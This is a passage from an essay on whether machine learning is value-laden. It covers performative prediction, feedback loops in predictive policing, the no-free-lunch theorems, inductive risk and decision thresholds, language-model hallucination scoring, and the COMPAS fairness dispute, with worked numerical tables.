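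Predictions can also change outcomes when the people concerned never hear of them. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account of models whose use alters the data they will later face. Suppose that a bank charges more interest to borrowers whom it considers risky, and that higher interest causes more of them to default. Let *p* be the default rate that the bank predicts for a group, and suppose that the actual rate is

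actual rate = 10% + *p*/2

If the bank first predicts a default rate of 10%, 15% of borrowers default. It retrains its model on that result, predicts 15%, and sees 17.5% default. After the next retraining the default rate is 18.75%, and it approaches 20%, where the prediction and the result agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at that point performatively stable, meaning that it best fits the data its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If each extra point of predicted risk caused more than one extra point of defaults, the bank's predictions would keep rising.

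At 20% the model is perfectly accurate, yet the bank's own prices cause half the defaults. The prediction here helps to make a fact, but it does so through ordinary causes, and anyone can check how many borrowers defaulted.

In predictive policing, where software forecasts where crimes will happen, crime records can change while the amount of crime stays the same. Rehak reports that some of these forecasts were right less than 1% of the time and that others pointed disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods. He blames the assumption that crime follows fixed laws, as earthquakes do. But forecasts can go wrong even if crime is perfectly regular. Two districts might each have 100 crimes a month and share ten patrols, each of which discovers three crimes a month. The north starts with six patrols, and every month the software moves one more patrol to the district with more recorded crime. By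 the fifth month, all ten patrols are in the north, which records 30 crimes while the south records none, although each district still has 100.

| Month | Patrols, north | Patrols, south | Crimes recorded, north | Crimes recorded, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 27 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Each month's records seem to confirm the previous forecast. A milder rule that allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime would keep them at six and four, so the imbalance would neither grow nor correct itself. Real police forces also learn of crimes from the public, which weakens the loop, although people in some districts may be less willing to call the police.

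An analyst who knew where the patrols had been could correct the first four months of records, just as one who knew the detection rates could correct the data on released prisoners in the two districts. This method would not work for the fifth month, because no patrol is left in the south to discover any of its 100 crimes.

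## The argument that learning needs prior assumptions

To estimate crime in the south in that fifth month, an analyst would have to assume something the records don't contain, for example that crime there had stayed at its earlier level. Several philosophers argue that every prediction from data depends on an assumption like this, and that social values enter through it. The argument has four steps.

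1. Any finite set of data is consistent with more than one conclusion about cases outside it.
2. To reach a conclusion about those cases, a learner therefore needs assumptions that the data do not supply.
3. Nobody can choose among such assumptions without relying on social values.
4. Decisions learned from data are therefore value-laden.

Johnson applies this argument to machine learning and concludes that algorithms that affect people's lives cannot be value-free even in principle. Participants in the debate disagree about how people choose the assumptions, but hardly any deny that learning needs them.

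### Why the facts alone are not enough

Johnson uses Antony's term "Dragnet objectivity" for the ideal of drawing conclusions from the facts alone, without speculation or emotion. The name comes from the American television series *Dragnet*, in which police sergeant Joe Friday wanted "just the facts". Johnson thinks this ideal is surprisingly common in popular ideas of science and helps explain why people expect programs to be more objective than officials. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues against the similar belief that machine learning lets scientists generalise from data without any theory.

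The ideal fails because of a problem that the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Suppose that every released prisoner with a certain kind of record has reoffended so far. Logic can't prove that the next one will, since there is no contradiction in supposing that he won't. Experience can't prove it either. Patterns like this have usually continued, but using that as a reason to expect them to continue now assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which is what needed proving. Hume thought that people make this assumption by instinct.

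Even if the past is a guide, past observations don't determine which pattern will continue. Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. Someone who expects future emeralds to be green and someone who expects them to be grue are both extending an unbroken pattern, but they disagree about the colour of the emeralds that miners will dig up in 2031.

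### A proof with eight kinds of prisoner

A small example shows exactly why learning needs assumptions. It is adapted from one about bowls of oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021). Suppose a prison service records three risk factors: whether a prisoner first offended as a minor, has been in prison before, and is leaving without a job. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of prisoner. For simplicity, suppose that all prisoners of the same kind behave alike. The service has seen five of the eight kinds.

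| First offended as a minor | In prison before | No job | Reoffends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three kinds remain unseen. Kind A first offended as a minor and has no job, kind B first offended as a minor and has been in prison before, and kind C has all three risk factors. At least three rules fit everything the service has seen:

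- *Count*: people with two or more risk factors reoffend.
- *Pair*: people who have been in prison before and have no job reoffend, whatever their age at the first offence.
- *Exact*: only the one kind already known to reoffend does so.

The unseen kinds could turn out in eight ways, and the next table shows how many of each rule's three predictions would be right.

| A reoffends | B reoffends | C reoffends | Count | Pair | Exact |
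|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| No | No | No | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | | | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No other rule could do better on average. Whatever a rule predicts about kind A, it is right in four of the eight possibilities, and the same is true of B and C. Every rule therefore averages 1.5 correct predictions out of 3.

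The gap between observed and possible cases is much larger in real systems. If each of RisCanvi's 43 features had only two possible values, there would be about 8.8 trillion possible combinations, and the 17,542 Catalan releases could cover at most about two in every billion.

Tom Mitchell's 1980 argument that a learner without inductive bias cannot generalise works in the same way. A program that gave equal weight to all eight possibilities consistent with its data could take a vote among them, but the vote on each unseen kind would always be four to four. Suppose the service now assumes that only the number of risk factors matters, and that having more of them never makes reoffending less likely. Only five rules satisfy this assumption, since the number needed for reoffending could be zero, one, two or three, or nobody might reoffend. The records rule out all of these except Count. Without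 the assumption, the records could not single out Count, and they do not support the assumption over its rivals.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) revisits a general version of this result that he published in the 1990s. It implies that, for problems with two possible answers, every learning algorithm is wrong about half the time on cases outside its training data, averaged over all possible situations with equal weight. Researchers often choose between learning methods by hiding part of the data, training each method on the rest, and keeping the one that best predicts the hidden part. By the theorem, a researcher who always kept the method that predicted it worst would do equally well on that same average.

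The equal weights are a strong assumption. In the prison example, they imply that kind C would still have a 50% chance of reoffending even if the service had watched all seven other kinds reoffend. Critics quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore call equal weighting the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible". It isn't surprising that all methods are equally good in such a universe.

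Equal weighting is not a neutral choice for someone who knows nothing either, because the result depends on how people describe the possibilities. With the two labels "reoffends" and "does not reoffend", equal weights make the chance of reoffending 50%. If the service splits the first label into violent and other offences, equal weights over the three labels raise it to 67%, although nothing about the prisoners has changed.

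Wolpert says that he uses equal weights, without recommending them, to show that an algorithm performs well only if it suits the problems it is applied to. People who trust an algorithm are therefore implicitly assuming that it suits their problems, and he had argued earlier that they need to justify this assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has given no good reason to assign weights to possible worlds at all.

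They point out that a weaker result needs no averaging. For any method that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. For example, if none of the unseen kinds reoffends, Count gets all three wrong and Exact gets all three right. This is enough to show that learning needs assumptions, so the second step of the argument holds even if Wolpert's averaging is a mistake.

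Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, tries to get from the theorem to values more directly. She argues that the theorem implies predictive accuracy cannot favour one theory over another. Other scientific virtues, such as simplicity, then need a justification too, and she doubts that anyone can give a purely epistemic one. She thinks non-epistemic values are the natural way to supply it. This approach is attractive because a theorem holds for every subject and inquirer, whereas an argument from historical episodes may apply only to those episodes.

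However, Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, deny that the theorem makes all hypotheses equally accurate on average. Sterkenburg explains that the claim of equal accuracy depends on the equal weights. Without them, the theorem is only a more precise way of saying that data underdetermine conclusions, and Dotan still has to show that values must determine which conclusion to draw. I think this reply is right. A prison service may assume that the effects of risk factors add together because it believes reoffending works that way, and that belief is an attempt to be accurate.

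### Kuhn's virtues and Longino's

The case for social values therefore depends on how people choose their assumptions. In a 1973 lecture, Thomas Kuhn responded to critics who said he had made the choice between theories a matter of "mob psychology". He listed five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He called them values because they influence a choice without determining it, and two scientists who accept all five may still weigh them differently. Later writers called them epistemic values, and defenders of the value-free ideal could then argue that scientists should choose theories by these values alone.

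Longino drew up a rival list from feminist work on science. Its virtues are empirical adequacy, novelty, ontological heterogeneity (allowing for different kinds of thing), complexity of interaction, applicability to human needs, and diffusion of power. Empirical adequacy is close to Kuhn's accuracy, so both lists require a theory to fit the evidence. They conflict over how to choose between theories that fit it about equally well. Kuhn's consistency includes agreement with theories that scientists already accept, whereas Longino counts differing from those theories as a virtue, which she calls novelty.

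Johnson finds two arguments in Longino's work against separating epistemic values from social ones. One, the justification argument, concerns why anyone should prefer one list of values to the other. Feminists favour novelty because accepted theories have helped to hide women's subordination. According to Longino, people who favour consistency with those theories are satisfied with the way things are. If both preferences rest on social values, Kuhn's list is no more neutral than hers. Johnson sees the same problem when an engineer chooses between a simple model and a more flexible one. The engineer can call simplicity a virtue, but will probably have to mention what the program is for to explain why simplicity matters more than flexibility here.

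Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to calling consistency and simplicity "values". People are free to choose their values and pursue them as ends, he argues, whereas consistency and simplicity are means of getting closer to the truth, and whether they work depends on the world. An inconsistent theory must contain at least one falsehood, whatever values people hold. Simplicity is harder to defend in general, but Norton thinks it can stand in for facts about a particular subject. For example, astronomers who put the earth at the centre had to treat the planets' coordinated wobbles as a coincidence. Copernicus's system was simpler because it explained them all by a common cause, the earth's own motion.

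This reply gives an epistemic reason to value consistency with accepted theories, namely that they have usually passed many tests. Longino could still make a better argument than the political one. If researchers in some field had ignored half the population for decades, their accepted theories would be poorly tested on that half, and a theory that departed from them might be more likely to be true. That would make novelty an epistemic virtue in that field without making consistency a political one.

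### The sleeping drug

According to the constitutive argument, which Johnson finds more convincing, a virtue like simplicity takes on the values of the society that uses it. Her example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992. The trials did not account for average differences in how men and women process the drug, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, research on sleeping drugs and driving found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson argues that researchers treated the male body as the standard case and that their preference for simplicity encouraged this, because the simplest theory in a society that already put men first was one that also put men first.

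A defender of the value-free ideal can rightly say that the dose was wrong because the researchers didn't follow the evidence far enough, and that anyone who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to test whether women needed less. But a preference for simplicity doesn't determine which differences to ignore or whose body to treat as standard. Suppose, for example, that a trial includes 90 men and 10 women, the best dose is 10 mg for every man and 5 mg for every woman, and the researchers have decided to recommend a single dose.

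| What the researchers minimise | Recommended dose | Error for each man | Error for each woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 10 mg | 0 mg | 5 mg |
| Average squared error | 9.5 mg | 0.5 mg | 4.5 mg |
| Largest error | 7.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |

Each of these doses is the most accurate by a different measure. The facts about the drug do not determine which measure to use. Under the two usual measures, nearly all the error falls on the women because there are few of them in the trial. Johnson makes a similar point about the choice of a loss function.

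The example gives less support to the claim that epistemic and social values can never be separated. Once researchers know that the sexes differ, they can recommend two doses and reduce every error in the table to zero. They would do this for the sake of accuracy, even if a political movement had first made them look for the difference. In other cases, researchers may have too little data on a small group to estimate a separate dose for it, and then they have to decide whose errors to reduce.

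### Reasons for thinking an assumption is true

Sterkenburg's reply begins with Hume's problem of induction. If nobody can ultimately justify any assumption about unseen cases, social values can't justify one either. A wish to treat prisoners equally is no evidence about whether kind A reoffends. So even if an assumption has no epistemic justification, it doesn't follow that values justify it.

Johnson suggests that justification has to stop somewhere, and that where to stop is a practical decision. Sterkenburg calls the suggestion natural but says it assumes that the designers must actively decide where to stop. People often stop giving reasons because nobody has raised a further doubt.

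It also matters whether a value motivates a choice or justifies it. Sterkenburg borrows an example of a politician who votes to expand health care for the elderly because he owns a nursing-home company. In public he says that the present system treats old people unfairly, which may be a good reason for the vote even though it isn't his. An engineer could likewise choose a simple model to please a manager when the evidence also supports that choice.

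Sterkenburg then divides a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning and an inductive bias suited to the subject. One such rule says to consider a limited set of candidate models and pick the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Mathematicians can justify this rule without knowing anything about prisons. Suppose there are K candidates and n past cases, drawn independently from the same population as the future ones. The chance that any candidate's error rate on the past cases differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most

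2K × e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 candidates and 2,120 cases, the chance that any candidate's measured error rate differs from its true rate by more than five percentage points is just under 5%. The rule will therefore very probably pick a candidate whose true error rate is within ten points of the best candidate's. Picking the candidate with the most errors would carry no such guarantee. But if the candidates included every possible way of labelling the 8.8 trillion kinds of prisoner, the same formula would require more than a quadrillion cases. The guarantee is useful only if someone has limited the candidates, and it compares the chosen model only with the others on the list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a model-relative justification.

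People can also have epistemic reasons for limiting the candidates. The team that built the 1989 digit reader knew that a stroke or corner that helps identify a digit in one part of an image is likely to help in another. They therefore designed a network that detected the same features everywhere in the image, which left far fewer numbers to adjust. They based this design on a belief about the shapes of digits, which was either right or wrong.

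Modern neural networks fit this account less well. Many are so flexible that classical theory gives no reason to expect them to generalise well, yet they do, and Sterkenburg says theorists do not yet understand why. Their inductive bias seems to come from the training procedure as well as the network's design. Engineers may therefore rely on assumptions they never deliberately chose and could not state.

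### What practical design adds

Sterkenburg does not conclude that machine learning is value-free. The digit team wanted as few misread digits as possible, but their training method could not work directly with a count of mistakes, so they minimised an average squared error instead. They also had to choose random starting values for the network. Knowledge about digits didn't settle either choice, and convenience played a part in both. Theorists, too, often assume that cases are drawn independently from one population partly because this makes the mathematics easier. That assumption would fail for a prison service's cases if the police changed their patrols every month.

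Sikorski and Liu think automation supports the idea that science could justify its claims using only epistemic values. They cite Robot Scientist, a system from 2004 that proposed hypotheses, designed and carried out experiments, and interpreted the results. They argue that only epistemic values were involved when it built and tested hypotheses. That may be true of its operation, but people had to design it, and as with the digit reader, they probably made some of their choices for convenience.

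Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with social and ethical values. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among philosophers who specialise in science and values that the value-free ideal is untenable. He sees no reason to treat practical considerations as less of a problem than other non-epistemic values. Practical values are enough to make a choice value-laden in the sense used so far, so a weak form of the argument's conclusion survives: nobody can build a working learning system from evidence alone, and people will make some of the choices that evidence leaves open for practical reasons.

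The argument does not establish Johnson's stronger conclusion that epistemic reasons cannot be separated from social and political values. The starting values of a digit reader probably favour nobody, while giving men and women the same dose harmed many people, and we could only discover this difference by examining each choice. The argument also gives no reason to prefer human decisions to automated ones. A parole board that has never met a prisoner of kind A also needs an assumption, and its members may find it harder than an engineer would to state their assumption.

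## The argument that accepting errors requires values

Suppose a parole board and an engineer share every assumption and agree that a prisoner has a 30% chance of reoffending. They still have to decide whether 30% is high enough to keep him in prison. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a conclusion, and the harm that would follow. Many think nobody can manage this risk without moral values.

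### Rudner's argument

The best-known version of the argument is in Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner based it on a step that even a perfect scientist has to take, because he thought it too weak to point out that scientists choose their problems for moral reasons or are only human.

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one always carries some risk of error.
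3. The scientist must therefore decide whether the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

Rudner took his examples from factory quality control. An inspector should be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can pass a batch of belt buckles on weaker evidence. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wasn't certain they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

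When a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, labels a prisoner "high risk", it does something very like accepting a hypothesis. The label could be wrong, so somebody has to choose how high the probability must be before the program applies it. Johnson compares two programs that detect human shapes in images. An accuracy of 75% would only be inconvenient in a program that switches on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy to avoid hitting pedestrians.

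### Working out the threshold

In the simplest case, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that a prisoner will reoffend. Let *F* be the cost of a false positive, meaning how much worse it is to flag someone who would not have reoffended than to leave that person alone. Let *M* be the cost of missing someone who does reoffend. Flagging a prisoner is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Not flagging has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is better when

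(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, it is 20%. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss, it is 90%. The next table shows the results of applying all three thresholds to the 100 released people who had scores of 10%, 30% and 70%, counting the less serious error as one unit of harm.

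| | Threshold 20% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Missed | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Total cost if the errors are equally bad | 38 | **22** | 30 |
| Total cost if a miss is four times as bad | **50** | 70 | 120 |
| Total cost if a false positive is nine times as bad | 310 | 70 | **30** |

The prison's records supply the first two rows, but they don't show which of the other three rows to use. More data could show how many extra months a wrongly flagged prisoner serves, or how badly reoffenders injure their victims, but it could not show how many months in prison are as bad as one assault.

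A prison service that keeps the software's default threshold of 50% still answers the question in practice, because it makes the same decisions as a service that considers the two errors equally bad. The formula also assumes that the costs are the same for everyone. If wrongly refusing parole does more harm to a prisoner with young children, her threshold should be higher, and the service then has to decide whether it may treat parents differently.

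### Reporting only the probability

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey denied Rudner's first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that a general scientific law has too many uses for anyone to weigh the consequences of each when deciding whether to accept it. He concluded that scientists should state how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others.

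This reply suits risk scores well. Suppose a prison service offers a training course to anyone with a risk above 20%, because an unnecessary course does little harm, but refuses parole only above 90%. A prisoner with a 30% risk should get both the course and parole. A single "high risk" label could not guide both decisions as the percentage does. Vendors describe their products in a similar way. Johnson notes that the guide to COMPAS, a risk score that judges across the United States use, puts the score in the first of five steps and leaves the later ones, including interpretation and planning, to officials.

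Rudner had foreseen this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and might be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis, so the scientist makes no decision that could carry a risk. Their opponents say that real scientists don't have such precise degrees of confidence and must eventually settle on a number. Johnson admits that a computer might come closer than a person to calculating probabilities from the evidence alone.

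Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but argues anew for his conclusion in the case of scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. That distinction matters for software too. A developer can privately remain unsure whether a prisoner's risk is 25% or 35%, but releasing a score that judges will rely on is a public act, and somebody has to decide that the score is good enough.

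Johnson's main answer is that even if updating probabilities on fixed evidence could be value-free, most programs do more than that. They classify new cases, and many automate the decision. Officials may also treat a bare percentage as a verdict, and Johnson cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings. These points, however, concern how people use programs. If a prison service installed a system that reported only percentages, Rudner's argument would apply much less to the system's final step. The case against that system would have to rest on how its developers arrived at the percentages.

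### Following a professional standard

Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that scientists commit themselves to certain standards of inference when they join the profession. Many, for example, report an effect only if it is statistically significant at the 5% level, so when they test for an effect that does not exist, they will wrongly report one about one time in twenty. A scientist who follows this rule doesn't have to make a moral judgement about the case in hand. The rule also has the advantage that she cannot lower the standard when she likes the result.

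But the profession had to choose 5%. Rudner had already quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the three levels in common use, 5%, 1% and 0.3%. A fixed level would also set the same standard of evidence for the poisonous drug and the belt buckles. Levi's reply shows that an individual can apply a threshold without consulting her own values, but the people who set the threshold still consult theirs. The reply is even weaker for engineers, because their nearest equivalent to the 5% rule is the 50% default in much of their software.

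### Doubtful evidence

Jeffrey and Levi both assume that scientists have their evidence before anyone needs to weigh errors. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that the weighing starts earlier. Her main example was a series of experiments in which researchers exposed rats to dioxin, a pollutant, to see whether it caused cancer. Experts often disagreed about whether a tissue sample was benign or cancerous. Suppose that 10 of 50 rats clearly had cancer and another 5 were doubtful. The cancer rate would be 20% without the doubtful cases and 30% with them. Someone who worried more about missing a danger than about needless regulation would have a reason to count them as cancerous. The researchers also had to choose how to extrapolate from the high laboratory doses to more realistic ones.

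People who label data for machine learning must also decide how to label doubtful cases, such as an arrest that led to no charge. Their choices affect the percentages that a model trained on those labels produces, but a parole board that reads "30%" cannot see those choices.

Telling the experts to call each sample whatever it most probably is treats the two errors as equally bad, even though it sounds like a concern for accuracy alone, because the formula above gives this rule a threshold of 50%. A better defence of Jeffrey is that scientists can report their doubt. Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, cite a 2013 article in which Betz argues that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by making uncertainty explicit and wording their findings carefully. In the rat example, the researchers could publish both rates.

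That works for one doubtful choice. But ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 versions of the result, and a parole board cannot use 1,024 percentages. The developers could report only the lowest and the highest, but that range may be too wide to be useful. For many prisoners, though, all the versions might fall on the same side of the threshold, much as Singh and Castillo's 78 models gave the same result for nearly 70% of the people released. The developers' values would then make no difference to the decision about those prisoners.

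### Guessing and abstaining in language models

A language model that is unsure of an answer can guess or admit that it doesn't know. The threshold formula applies here too, with a wrong answer in place of the false positive and a withheld right answer in place of the miss. If giving a wrong answer about a medicine is nine times as bad as withholding a right one, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Someone looking for leads in an old mystery might prefer a threshold of 20%.

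Scoring a test also requires a judgement about how much errors matter. If only right answers count, a model should always guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In its overall ranking of models from October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong guesses a weight of 5%, which is another judgement about how much each matters.

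Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, had rates of 4%.

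The rates alone cannot show that OpenAI considers wrong answers minor and Google considers them serious, because a model may guess often for two different reasons. Its developer may have wanted it to answer whenever it had a fair chance of being right. Or the developer may have wanted great caution, but the model is overconfident and assigns 95% confidence to answers when only a third of them are right. Overconfidence is a factual error, which better training could correct without anyone changing their view of how serious wrong answers are.

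Something similar may have happened in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. If OpenAI had only made the model more cautious, it would have lost some lucky guesses and its accuracy would probably have dropped. The newer model must either have more knowledge or be better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly.

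The rate also depends on how many questions a model gets right. Here are two invented models that each face 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 750 | 400 |
| Wrong | 150 | 180 |
| Partial answer or abstained | 100 | 420 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 30% |

Model B has half the rate of model A and gives more wrong answers.

### Which values may count

Even if some values have to influence conclusions, it doesn't follow that any value may do so in any way. Douglas distinguishes an indirect role, in which a value helps determine how much evidence is enough, from a direct role, in which it is a reason for the conclusion itself. She allows values only the indirect role when scientists accept or reject a claim. Ratti and Russo describe her example of an air pollutant study, where a false positive would cause alarm and unnecessary regulation, and a false negative would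 damage people's health. By Douglas's rule, a scientist who cares about health may accept weaker evidence that the pollutant is toxic, but may not treat a wish for clean air as evidence.

Inside a trained model, the two roles are harder to tell apart. Suppose developers train a risk model with a loss function that counts each missed reoffender four times. With the usual loss functions, a prisoner whose real risk is 20% will get a score of 50%, because the extra weight turns odds of one to four into even odds. Flagging people above 50% on this model picks out the same prisoners as flagging people above 20% on an ordinary one. The value judgement has only determined how much evidence is enough, so Douglas's rule seems to permit it. But an official who reads the score as a 50% chance of reoffending will be wrong, and may use the number for a purpose the developers didn't intend. It is safer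 to leave the probabilities alone and put the value judgement in the threshold, where people can see and debate it. This fits Rudner's conclusion that objectivity lies at least partly in being precise about the value judgements one makes.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* takes it as settled that machine learning is value-laden, and sorts the proposals for separating legitimate from illegitimate values by where they draw the line:

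- *At the value itself.* Fairness may count, for example, and racial preference may not.
- *At its consequences.* Any value may count if it leads to good results, which engineers usually take to mean good performance on technical measures.
- *At its role.* Douglas's rule belongs here, as does Elizabeth Anderson's, that values must not drive an inquiry to a conclusion fixed in advance.
- *At other people's expectations.* Developers' choices should follow the standards that others expect them to meet.
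- *At the social system.* The whole institution must meet certain conditions, such as Longino's conditions for open criticism.

A list of approved values is hard to draw up in a diverse society because people disagree about what belongs on it and which value comes first. Judging values by performance overlooks any harm that the performance measure leaves out. The paper describes a recruitment tool that rated "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and "I am interested in a software development role" as neutral, then added up the ratings for each applicant. The tool might classify the tone of every sentence correctly and still be a bad way to choose staff.

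The paper therefore proposes a test for the rules themselves, called contextual adequacy. A rule about values is acceptable only if it leads to systems that suit their purpose, users, methods and background assumptions. The recruitment tool shows why this test is better than judging by performance alone. But it gives little help in judging the purpose itself. A score designed to keep as many people as possible in prison could suit its purpose and users perfectly. The paper accepts that people may reject some purposes outright, and they would need a moral argument about prisons to reject this one.

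## The argument that measures of fairness conflict

People can agree on a score's purpose and on how bad each kind of mistake is, but still disagree about whether it treats groups equally. In 2016, journalists and a software company used the same records to reach opposite conclusions about whether a risk score was fair. Several teams of researchers then proved that almost no score could have satisfied both sides. Some scholars inferred from these proofs that nobody can make predictions without bias.

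### The dispute over COMPAS

The score was COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 based on questions about past arrests, work, housing, drug use and crime among friends and family, but not race. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

In its May 2016 article *Machine Bias*, the news organisation ProPublica accused the score of bias against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years, so "reoffended" here means arrested again in that period. The counts are in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters treated every score above 4 as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

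| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| The same, as a share of those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| The same, as a share of those flagged | 37% | 41% |
| Reoffenders not flagged, as a share of reoffenders | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, and they used the same counts of defendants who were flagged by the program but did not reoffend, 805 Black and 349 white. ProPublica divided each count by everyone in the group who did not reoffend, which gives false positive rates of 45% and 23%. Northpointe looked instead at everyone in the group who was flagged. The flags were right for 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants, which the company considered equal treatment.

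In *Response to ProPublica*, published by equivant, the brand that now sells COMPAS, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. It argues that an unbiased score will naturally produce different error rates for groups whose scores are distributed differently, and it calls ProPublica's error figures "of no practical use" to people working in criminal justice. The second point has some merit, because a judge knows the score but not what the defendant will do, so she needs to know how often a high-risk flag is right.

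A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares instead about how likely the program was to flag him anyway. ProPublica answered Northpointe from the defendant's point of view. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. A stricter cut-off would not have closed the gap either. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly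 flagged.

### Why the two measures could not both be equal

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are tied together by a simple equation. Let *p* be the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. Let PPV be the predictive value, the share of flags that are right. In a group of *N* people there are *Np* reoffenders, and the program misses a share FNR of them, so

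right flags = Np × (1 − FNR)

For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If 60% of flags are right, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three right ones. So

wrong flags = Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people who don't reoffend, which is N(1 − p). That gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

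If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

| | City | County |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 80 |
| Predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |

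The program's flags are equally reliable in both places, and it misses the same share of reoffenders. But someone who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be flagged in the city. To bring the city's false positive rate down to 10% while keeping its flags 60% reliable, the program could flag only 125 people there, 75 of them correctly, and it would miss 85% of the city's reoffenders.

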